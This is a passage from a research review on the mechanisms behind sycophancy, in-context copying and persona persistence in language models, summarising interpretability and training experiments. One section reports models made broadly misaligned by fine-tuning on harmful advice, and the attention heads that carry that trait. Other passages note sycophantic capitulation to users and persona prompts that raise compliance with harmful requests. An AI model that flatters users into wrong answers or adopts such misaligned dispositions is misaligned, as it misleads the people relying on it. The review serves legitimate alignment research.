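In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied opinions, which are closer to a persona than sums are. They used four-option science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a mistaken belief, such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

To separate the heads that carry the opinion from those that retrieve whatever answer the model will give, the researchers made a third version of each question. It contained no opinion, and the correct answer had swapped letters with a wrong one. The model's answer also changed to B in this version, but B was now correct. A head that matters in both cases probably retrieves answers, while one that matters only after an opinion probably carries the opinion.

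The two groups of heads were in different parts of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion started to have an effect at about layer 12, and answer retrieval began at layer 17. Disabling a small set of the earlier heads removed most of the model's agreement with the mistaken user and barely reduced its accuracy when no one had stated an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion's effect was spread over more heads.

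To test whether these opinion heads were copying words, Chen and colleagues replaced the letter with a description. A user who wanted the answer hydrogen now said that it was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", which shares no words with the answer. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same as before, and the early heads' effects correlated at 0.86 with their effects in the original version. The overlap was also eight out of ten in questions without options and in conversations where the user contradicted an answer the model had already given.

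The researchers also measured the opinion heads' prefix-matching and copying scores. Neither was high, so these heads are not typical induction heads. This rules out the usual mechanism for copying tokens, but not the copying of meanings. Feucht and colleagues needed a different score to find concept induction heads, because tests with random tokens contain no meaning to copy. A head that carries "hydrogen" forward from a description of hydrogen could well be doing something similar to what concept induction heads do.

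When the user merely asked "Are you sure?", only four of the model's top ten heads were the same, and several of the others appeared to suppress its original answer. A model can therefore give way to its user in two similar-looking conversations while relying on different heads in each. The same could be true of two personas, or of one persona at different points in a conversation.

Every opinion in the main experiments came from the user, so the heads might carry any answer that was just asserted, regardless of who asserted it. If the same heads responded much less to an opinion attributed to a stranger, that would suggest they use information about the speaker. Even then, carrying a person's answer to one question is far simpler than predicting their answer to a different one.

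### Heads shared by misaligned models

These experiments mostly concern tasks or single answers. None of them measures a held-out behaviour after disabling copying heads in a model that has picked up a persona from its context. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, measure a broad trait after interfering with heads, but the trait comes from training.

Researchers trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. All three became misaligned on other subjects too. For each copy, they found a direction in the activations that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then moved the output of one head at a time from the trained copy into the original model, to see which heads pushed the original furthest along that direction.

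Of 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five in all three copies. To test whether the top five affected behaviour, the researchers replaced those heads' outputs in each copy with the original model's and generated 144 answers to nine questions. They compared the results with those for ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Advice used in training | Misaligned answers, no heads replaced (%) | Top five heads replaced (%) | Random heads replaced (%) |
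|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Money | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

For money and sports, replacing five heads removed roughly three-quarters of the misaligned answers, while replacing random heads didn't reduce them. The effect was smaller for medicine, where replacing random heads produced about a third of the drop. The answers remained at least as coherent, so the improvement didn't come from damaging the model.

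The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between trained copies. Haseeb and Tahir put the heads' outputs from one copy into another and measured the model's preference for misaligned answers. On average, this restored between 59 and 119 per cent of the preference that the second copy's own heads had contributed. Medical and sports advice share little wording, so these heads seem to carry something broader than either subject.

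These heads could carry a represented character, a general preference for reckless answers, or a feature of style that goes with misaligned text. The test doesn't distinguish these possibilities, and it used only nine questions and one base model. The researchers also selected the heads by their effect on misalignment, without measuring how much the heads copy. A trained copy of the model can give a harmful answer without an earlier harmful reply in the conversation, so these heads could be essential to the trait without helping to carry a persona forward from the context.

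## Experiments that train models to copy less or more

Disabling heads in a trained model can disrupt other parts that learned to work with them, and it doesn't show whether the model needed the heads during training. Training a model that never comes to rely on copying avoids both problems, because its other parts develop without it. If the model can still perform a task, copying isn't necessary for that task. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the altered training might have harmed the model in other ways.

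### Training without credit for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss on every token. HAPAX ignores the loss on a token if that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context, because an induction head could have predicted it. The model still reads these tokens but isn't trained to predict them.

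In "My bank loves fees. My bank hates cash", HAPAX leaves the second "bank" out of the training loss because "My bank" has occurred before. It includes "hates", where an induction head would have wrongly predicted "loves". In general, whenever the current token has occurred before and the next token is included in the loss, the next token differs from every token that followed the current one earlier. HAPAX therefore penalises this kind of copying as well as no longer rewarding it.

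The researchers trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For the HAPAX model, they ignored the loss on 31.7 per cent of those tokens. To test copying, they showed each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's.

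To check whether HAPAX copied badly only because it had learned from fewer tokens, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 training steps, this model copied correctly 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for HAPAX, so HAPAX copied badly because of which tokens it ignored.

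The HAPAX model also had fewer induction heads. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 during training, but only one of the HAPAX model's did. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six made the correct token less likely, as we'd expect if training had penalised copying.

### Tasks whose answers are not in the context

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. Each prompt had five examples. Some tasks reuse the same few answers, so the correct answer may appear among the examples by chance. The researchers repeated the tests with examples that never contained the correct answer.

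| Type of task | Ordinary model (%) | HAPAX (%) | Ordinary model, answer kept out (%) | HAPAX, answer kept out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With the usual examples, the models differed significantly on 22 tasks, and HAPAX did better on 13 of them. When the answer was kept out of the examples, they differed significantly on 28, and HAPAX did better on 26.

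The second comparison probably makes HAPAX look better than it is. In a prompt such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", every answer follows a colon, and HAPAX training teaches a model not to repeat what followed the colon before. That helps when none of the earlier answers fits the new item but hurts when one does, which may be why HAPAX did so badly on sentence-level tasks with the usual examples. But a model can't produce "Cairo" just by avoiding "Athens" and "Beijing", so the HAPAX model must have learned to work out new answers from examples. It began to do so at about the same point in training as the ordinary model.

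But HAPAX was worse at ordinary prediction. After 5,000 steps, its loss on new text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the model that ignored random tokens. On a natural-log scale, this means HAPAX typically gave the correct token about a third of the probability that the ordinary model did. Its in-context learning score, which Olsson and colleagues measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, got worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that an induction head couldn't have predicted, HAPAX did at least as well as the ordinary model, and the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared. That improvement therefore seems to have come mainly from copying.

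HAPAX matches exact tokens, so a model could still learn to copy from near matches, such as "National" with and without a space before it. A stricter version also ignored pairs that closely resembled an earlier pair, bringing the share of tokens ignored to 52.5 per cent. This reduced copying of random tokens by 89 per cent. With the usual examples, the stricter model beat the ordinary one on only 7 of the 24 tasks where they differed, but when the answer was kept out of the examples, it won on 16 of 26. The stricter model may have done worse on some tasks because looser copying helps with them, or because it had too little left to learn from. The random control can't distinguish these explanations, because it ignored far fewer tokens.

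HAPAX doesn't remove the copying of meanings. Concept induction heads and function vector heads still formed, and the model still needed the function vector heads for these tasks. The experiment is therefore evidence that learning from examples doesn't depend on strong literal copying, but concept copying could still explain it.

### From induction heads to function vector heads

In ordinary training, many function vector heads start out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may help the model develop a better mechanism, which then replaces it. Some function vector heads never had high induction scores, though, so this can't be true of all of them.

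Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is spread over more tokens. The ablation results are evidence against this, because function vector heads with lower induction scores still mattered.

Training could turn a head that copies words into one that passes on the relation between them. In the list "hot, cold; tall, short; early,", an induction head at the last comma attends to the words that followed earlier commas, "cold" and "short". Copying either word would be wrong here, but their positions may also hold information about how each answer relates to the word before it. If they do, training can change what the head passes on, from the answer itself to the relation "opposite", which later layers can apply to "early". The head's attention can then shift to wherever the relation is clearest.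 These steps are a guess, but the function induction heads that Ye and colleagues found are similar, since they attend to earlier answers and carry forward the way each one differs from the normal answer.

Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to test whether function vector heads depend on them. HAPAX comes close to that test, and function vector heads still formed, so they don't seem to need strong copying. HAPAX doesn't rule out that learning where to attend helps them form, because some heads in its models still attended to the right place without promoting the token there.

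Şahin and colleagues found a possible source for this attention. They took the output of an early layer containing a previous-token head from the partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Previous-token heads are also useful for other tasks, such as joining the pieces of a word, so a slight tendency towards induction may arise with almost no training for induction itself.

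The short training run also limits what HAPAX can show. Yin and Steinhardt saw function vector heads appear at about step 16,000 of 143,000 and strengthen until the end. The HAPAX models used the same training settings but stopped at step 19,900, so differences that develop later would not have shown up.

### Training on extra copying

If a shortage of induction heads limited learning from examples, training a model to form more of them should improve that learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by mixing short copying exercises into ordinary training text. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models got exercises with the second copy reversed, or a mixture of both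 kinds. All models of a given size were trained with the same amount of computation, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

At 130 million and 500 million parameters, models trained with the exercises had slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, but did no better on tasks with a few examples. At one billion parameters, however, the model trained only on natural text had higher induction scores and did best on a set of 19 simple tasks, such as choosing an item from a list. The evidence that stronger induction heads don't help therefore comes from the two smaller sizes. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the exercises may also have made the largest model less capable by displacing natural text.

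They then disabled the 2 per cent of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, or the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in the average score on the 19 tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text, induction heads disabled (%) | Natural text, random heads disabled (%) | With exercises, induction heads disabled (%) | With exercises, random heads disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
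| 130 million | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 500 million | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

The models trained on natural text lost the most at every size, although at the smaller sizes they had fewer induction heads. So you can't tell how much a model depends on its induction heads by counting them. The exact drops are less reliable, since disabling random heads improved the smallest model's score by 17 per cent.

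Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises produced several heads that could replace one another. If so, the models trained with exercises may depend on copying as much as the others do and merely have more spare heads.

### A separate component for copying

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave models a dedicated component for copying. At each step, this component spreads its attention over the earlier positions in the text, and the probability it gives a word is the total attention on the positions that hold that word. The model combines this with its ordinary prediction:

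P(v) = (1 − λ) × P_ordinary(v) + λ × P_copy(v)

Here v is a possible next token, and λ (between 0 and 1) is how much the model relies on the copying component at that step. The model learns when to raise λ through ordinary next-token training, without anyone marking which words to copy.

Godey and Artzi trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and tested them on 64 random tokens followed by the same 64. They counted a head as an induction head if, on average, more than 0.3 of its attention went to the correct earlier token. The models with the copying component copied better than ordinary models, even though they had four such heads and ordinary models had 13 to 15. A model with few induction heads may therefore still copy a great deal.

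The new models also predicted uncopied words better and scored slightly higher on standard tests. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain to the way the component passes training signals back to the rest of the model, and blocking those signals removed most of the benefit. The gain is therefore weak evidence that heads freed from copying learned something more useful.

For studying personas, the component's main attraction is that researchers could turn it off by setting λ to zero. Suppose that, in the conversation about money, λ is 0.6 at the start of the next reply, and "Sure" has a probability of 0.9 from the copying component and 0.2 from the ordinary prediction. Its overall probability is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.62, and turning the component off lowers it to 0.2. The component gives "March" a probability of zero because the word isn't in the transcript, so turning it off could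 only make "March" more likely. (These numbers are invented.)

The value of λ alone wouldn't distinguish copying from speaker inference, though, because the model sets it using everything it has computed from the text so far, which could include an estimate of who is speaking. A model that had inferred that the speaker is a cynic might use the copying component to reproduce the cynic's catchphrases.

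### Giving these models a persona

None of these experiments gave a model a persona. They used small models and scored them mostly on tasks with definite answers. Şahin and colleagues' largest model had 2.8 billion parameters and showed similar trends. Nearly all the models were base models, which have had no post-training, although Godey and Artzi also trained their largest ones to follow instructions and tested them on mathematics and coding. A base model has no default assistant for a persona to displace, and a model that gets only about a fifth of simple tasks right may not be able to play a character well.

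Şahin and colleagues have released their models, however, so researchers could test them with a dialogue in which one character answers several questions cynically and uses a few catchphrases, then measure the probability the models assign to prepared continuations. This would suit small models better than judging text they generate freely.

One score would measure repeated wording by how much higher the log-probability of the catchphrases is after the cynical dialogue than after a dialogue with a neutral character. The other would measure held-out traits. For a question on a new subject, researchers would subtract the log-probability of a kind answer from that of a cynical answer of similar length, and measure how much this difference rose after the cynical dialogue. Neither answer should reuse words or ideas from the dialogue, because HAPAX models avoid repeated pairs of tokens and any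 model might copy meanings.

Suppose the cynical dialogue raised the ordinary model's scores by 2.0 for wording and 0.3 for traits. If the HAPAX model's scores rose by 0.5 and 0.3, strong literal copying would not be necessary for the trait to persist. If they rose by 0.5 and 0.05, copying might matter, or the HAPAX model might simply be worse at following a dialogue. A model that ignored random tokens could help decide between these explanations, but training of the existing one stopped after 5,000 steps, so researchers would have to train it longer. If the trait score didn't rise even in the ordinary model, the models would be too small for the test.

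Assigning the cynical lines to the other character in the dialogue would also test speaker inference. If the model infers a character's traits from that character's lines, the original character's trait score should fall, even though the same words are still there to copy.

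## What happens in long conversations

In an ordinary long conversation, a persona's phrases, opinions and manner build up together, so watching the persona continue or fade doesn't show which of them is responsible. Researchers learn more by removing or rewriting the assistant's turns in a finished conversation and regenerating the next reply.

### Replaying conversations without the old replies

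Huang and colleagues tested four models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, on 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. They generated each reply from the full transcript and from four shorter versions, then had GPT-5 judge which reply was better and which kept to the topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with each shorter version as with the full transcript, counting small losses as ties.

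| What the model received | Comparable quality | Comparably on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 | 4 |
| Latest exchange and the new message | 3 | 4 |
| User's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 | 2 |
| New message only | 0 | 0 |

In the main test, the old replies came from the original conversations, so other models had written most of them. When the researchers gave the models their own replies instead, two of the four did better with placeholders than with the full transcript.

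Models often don't need their earlier replies, because users often don't refer to them. About 36 per cent of the messages after the first made sense on their own. Leaving those replies out can save computation, but the result is weak evidence about personas because the judge didn't assess whether a reply sounded like the same speaker.

### Wording, content and stance

The replies that earlier material made worse are better evidence of what carries over. Another model sorted GPT-5.2's faulty replies, about 14 per cent of the total, into five categories. The categories describe only the errors, so the mechanisms in the last column below are an interpretation. The examples come from several models.

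| Fault | Replies | Example | What is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old task or assumption overrides the new request | 39 | Asked to reflect on its answer, the model writes another tutorial | Content and form |
| Unsuitable code | 30 | A setting for one plotting method turns up in code for another | Wording |
| False fact | 27 | Two novels wrongly listed as having child narrators reappear in an abstract | Content |
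| Reasoning pattern | 6 | A long run of sentences opening with "Also" gets longer | Wording and form |
| Misused formula | 1 | The model reuses a formula but reverses its meaning | Content |

None of these is clearly a repeated stance. The closest is the overridden request, but a wrong idea of what the user wants isn't a disposition like cynicism. The judge could have missed persistent stances, because it had no category for them and was instructed to flag only carry-over that was clearly harmful or incorrect. It would have passed an assistant that stayed cynical but gave sound advice, so the 14 per cent is not an estimate of how often personas persist.

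Some of the cases fit literal copying well. In one, a user corrected GPT-5.2's code for drawing a chart. The model adopted the function names from the correction but kept an invented package path from its own earlier reply, so every part of the faulty line was already in the context.

Copying from earlier replies can also lead a model to an answer that appears in none of them. In one maths problem, the user gave the height of a tree, and Qwen3-4B assumed that the trunk was a cylinder ten inches across, with a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. Over the next four turns, it used the number from each reply to calculate the next, getting 35.4 cubic feet of usable wood, 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and finally earnings of $97.80. The right answer was $96, which the model found when placeholders replaced its old replies.

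A model could maintain a cynical persona by copying the premise that people are out for themselves from earlier in the conversation, then reasoning from it to a sour remark about visiting a sick friend. The remark would count as held-out behaviour because it was new to the conversation, even though the model had inferred nothing about the speaker. Researchers who test held-out behaviour therefore need cases where the answer doesn't follow from any premise in the context.

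### Rewording a mistake without removing it

If a model repeats a mistake because it literally copies its old replies, rewording those replies should make it repeat the mistake less. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports something close to this test. It uses exercises that split a complete question over several messages, which can lead a model to guess too early and then stick to its guess. The paper compares four ways of presenting 107 conversations about database queries to the same model.

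| Context for the answers | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 56.1 |
| Transcript condensed by another model | 53.3 |
| Assistant's replies removed | 69.2 |
| Transcript rebuilt from the user's messages | 75.7 |

The condensing model had instructions to preserve the content, and it changed the wording but kept the misunderstandings. A repeat of that test scored only 47.7 per cent, which was no improvement. This suggests that the mistakes persisted through their meaning. The result isn't conclusive, because condensing may also have lost details that the model needed, hiding some benefit from the new wording. The rebuilt version kept a record of earlier work that an analysing model had judged correct, so it did more than remove text.

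Huang and colleagues got better results from summaries, but their summaries reduced each reply to one sentence, which left out most of its content, including many mistakes. The two findings are compatible if content matters more than wording.

The analysing model, which worked out what the user wanted, was also vulnerable to the assistant's replies. Normally it saw only the user's messages. When the researchers also showed it the assistant's replies, the final accuracy fell from 80 to 40 per cent in maths, from 53 to 11 in programming and from 32 to 8 in database questions. Telling it to rely only on what the user had stated didn't bring accuracy back to its original level. These were single runs on questions chosen for their difficulty, but the drops are large.

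This is hard to explain as a speaker staying in character, because the reviewer had no reason to treat the assistant's mistakes as its own. Copying of content explains it more easily, and so does ordinary trust, since a reader can adopt someone else's false assumption without becoming like that person. A misreading of a task can spread without any persona, so researchers shouldn't take its persistence as evidence of one.

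Removing the assistant's replies also removes information the model may need, which matters for experiments on personas. In a set of customer-service tasks, the models solved between 68 and 79 per cent with the full transcript and none without the assistant's turns, because those turns held the results of every diagnostic check. A persona might likewise seem to vanish only because the model has lost the context of the conversation. A fairer test would replace each cynical reply with a neutral one that gives the same facts.

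The researchers also took 111 passages from the assistant's side of 30 conversations and generated the final answer repeatedly with and without each one. The average passage made almost no difference, but 16 changed the accuracy by at least 25 percentage points, compared with about nine expected by chance. Nobody has yet done this with a persona, where the two explanations predict that different passages matter. If the model copies concepts, removing the passage closest in meaning to the new answer should have the largest effect. If it infers who is speaking, the largest effect should come from removing the passage that reveals most about the speaker, even if that passage is about a different topic.

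### Where style belongs

Huang and colleagues' clearest example of repeated style is a conversation with a user who was designing recipe-storage software. In its working notes for the first answer, Qwen3-4B listed about 30 features in sentences that mostly began with "Also". Two turns later, it wrote more than 50 such sentences. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with placeholders, it reasoned in ordinary paragraphs and gave a short, organised answer. But literal copying would be enough to explain the repetition, because the word "Also" recurred along with the pattern.

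Reply length is a better candidate for a feature of style that carries over without shared words. When summaries replaced the old replies, the median new reply became about a quarter shorter. However, the extra length with full replies may have come from repeated content, because they give a model more old material to go over again. In one example about a method for training neural networks, six of the eight points in the answer to the user's third question answered the second question instead.

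Psycholinguists use structural priming to separate form from wording. Someone who has just read "The bank lent the student some money" becomes more likely to say "The girl handed her brother a cup" instead of "The girl handed a cup to her brother". The sentence they read and the one they say share a structure but no nouns or verbs.

The same test suits language models because researchers can compare probabilities directly. Let A be the version without "to" and B the version with it. The priming effect is

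[log P(A | prime A) − log P(B | prime A)] − [log P(A | prime B) − log P(B | prime B)]

where prime A and prime B are earlier sentences with the matching structures. A positive value means that each structure makes itself more likely. Subtracting cancels any general preference for A or B. One word could still spoil the comparison, because "to" appears in prime B and in B. Adding an opening such as "To his surprise" to both primes would give the model a "to" to copy in either case.

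Copying nouns and verbs couldn't produce this effect, and neither could copying meanings, because A and B mean nearly the same thing. The model would have to carry forward a pattern more abstract than the words themselves. It still wouldn't need to represent a speaker, because the pattern is fully visible in the context.

Some features of style are closer to wording and others are closer to traits. Bullet points and headings are close to wording, because particular tokens produce them. Sentence structure is more abstract. Tone is closest to a trait, because a bitter remark about a new subject depends on having a bitter view of that subject.

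### Making a speech model say "purple"

Speech models offer a simpler example, in which copying is hard to mistake for a persona. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) studies models that listen and speak at the same time. These models produce output many times a second, even when only listening, so their context fills within minutes.

Researchers took 20 conversations for each of two models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, and forced the model to say "purple" up to 32 times. The word had not occurred in the previous two minutes. They then let the model speak freely for 20 seconds. Without the insertions, neither model said "purple". After 32 insertions, "purple" made up 28.4 per cent of PersonaPlex's words. It stayed below 10 per cent of Moshi's words at every number of insertions.

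No familiar type of person says "purple" every third or fourth word, so the experiment shows a word carrying over without a plausible character to explain it. The model could still have inferred that the conversation had become repetitive, as in the experiments on self-reinforcing text. The researchers also chose conversations that later became repetitive on their own, so the effect may be weaker in typical conversations.

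The effect of a repetition penalty also supports the copying explanation. The penalty lowers the score of any word that appears in the model's last 512 text tokens. In 40 long recordings, Moshi fell into sustained repetition 26 times without the penalty and never with it. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the penalty also weakened traits.

Even here, copying was only part of the cause. Moshi and PersonaPlex keep about four minutes of context and discard the oldest part as new speech arrives. Exempting only the first entry from this cut Moshi's repetitive runs from 26 to 4 and stopped it from descending into gibberish. That entry receives a large share of the attention, as the first token does in text models. A change in behaviour late in a conversation can therefore come from how the software manages memory, which neither explanation of personas covers.

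### Why an assigned persona fades

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found that personas faded over long conversations. They gave seven models a system prompt that assigned one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat or the computer HAL 9000. The conversations ran for more than 100 rounds but always fitted within the models' context windows, so the description of the character was there throughout and memory limits don't explain the fading.

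In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In the others, the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. A judge model scored each reply for the character's knowledge, its style and whether it stayed in character. All three scores fell in both kinds of conversation, and they fell further when the user asked for practical help.

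The researchers also stopped each conversation at ten evenly spaced points and gave the model separate tests. Its answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model without a persona. At first, the models with personas were also more willing than the ordinary assistant to answer harmful requests, but this difference shrank. Speaker inference predicts that the voice and the values would fade together, as they did here, but any general return to the default assistant would produce the same result.

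The persona's fading is hard to explain by copying, because early replies in character should supply phrases for later ones. Copying can explain the fading in the practical conversations if recipes and travel plans gradually fill the transcript with plain text, which the model then copies. It doesn't easily explain the fading in the interviews, where the user kept asking about the character.

Speaker inference has a less obvious problem. Suppose the model gives the character a probability of 0.9, and the character adds a theatrical flourish to 80 per cent of replies, compared with 10 per cent for the default assistant. The model should then produce a flourish with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. A flourish would raise the character's probability to 0.986, and a plain reply would lower it to 0.667. The average is

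0.73 × 0.986 + 0.27 × 0.667 = 0.90

which is where it started. This is true in general. If a model updates by Bayes' rule and draws its replies from its own predictions, those replies can't lower the character's probability on average. It would rise in some conversations and fall in others. A consistent decline needs another cause.

The user's messages could be one reason the persona fades, since people ask assistants for shortbread recipes more often than they ask characters such as vampires. The method of choosing replies could be another. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable next token instead of sampling at random. Suppose that, when asked for a recipe, the character adds a flourish 40 per cent of the time and the default assistant 5 per cent. If the model always gives the more likely kind of reply, it will always reply plainly, and each plain reply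 multiplies the odds that the speaker is the character by 0.60/0.95. Five plain replies lower the probability of the character from 0.9 to just under a half. This can't be the whole explanation, because the practical conversations began in character.

The description may also lose influence as it gets further back in the conversation, although an ideal predictor wouldn't discount evidence because of its age. To use a description of a vampire when answering a question about shortbread, the model has to apply the description's meaning rather than find a matching phrase. In Oskin's tests on Mistral-7B, matching by meaning failed over distances much shorter than the longest conversations, which ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model.

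The earlier study *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues) also found that assigning a persona may not keep a model consistent, and that larger models drifted more. It had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes. Because each agent responds to the other's drift as well as its own, the study provides weaker evidence about the effect of a model's own replies.

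By contrast, in Fraile Navarro's experiment with the agent Paul, a rich transcript sustained the persona after its description was gone. Recent replies may therefore affect the persona more than the description does, though the studies used different models and measures.

Researchers could test whether the model's plain replies weakened the persona by replaying the conversations with in-character replies in their place, keeping the character's description and the user's messages the same. If the plain replies were the cause, the persona should recover. If it stayed weak, distance from the description or the user's requests would be more likely causes. To distinguish copying from inference about the speaker, the new replies would also have to avoid the character's usual phrases and ideas, and the tests would have to measure behaviour that hadn't appeared in the conversation.
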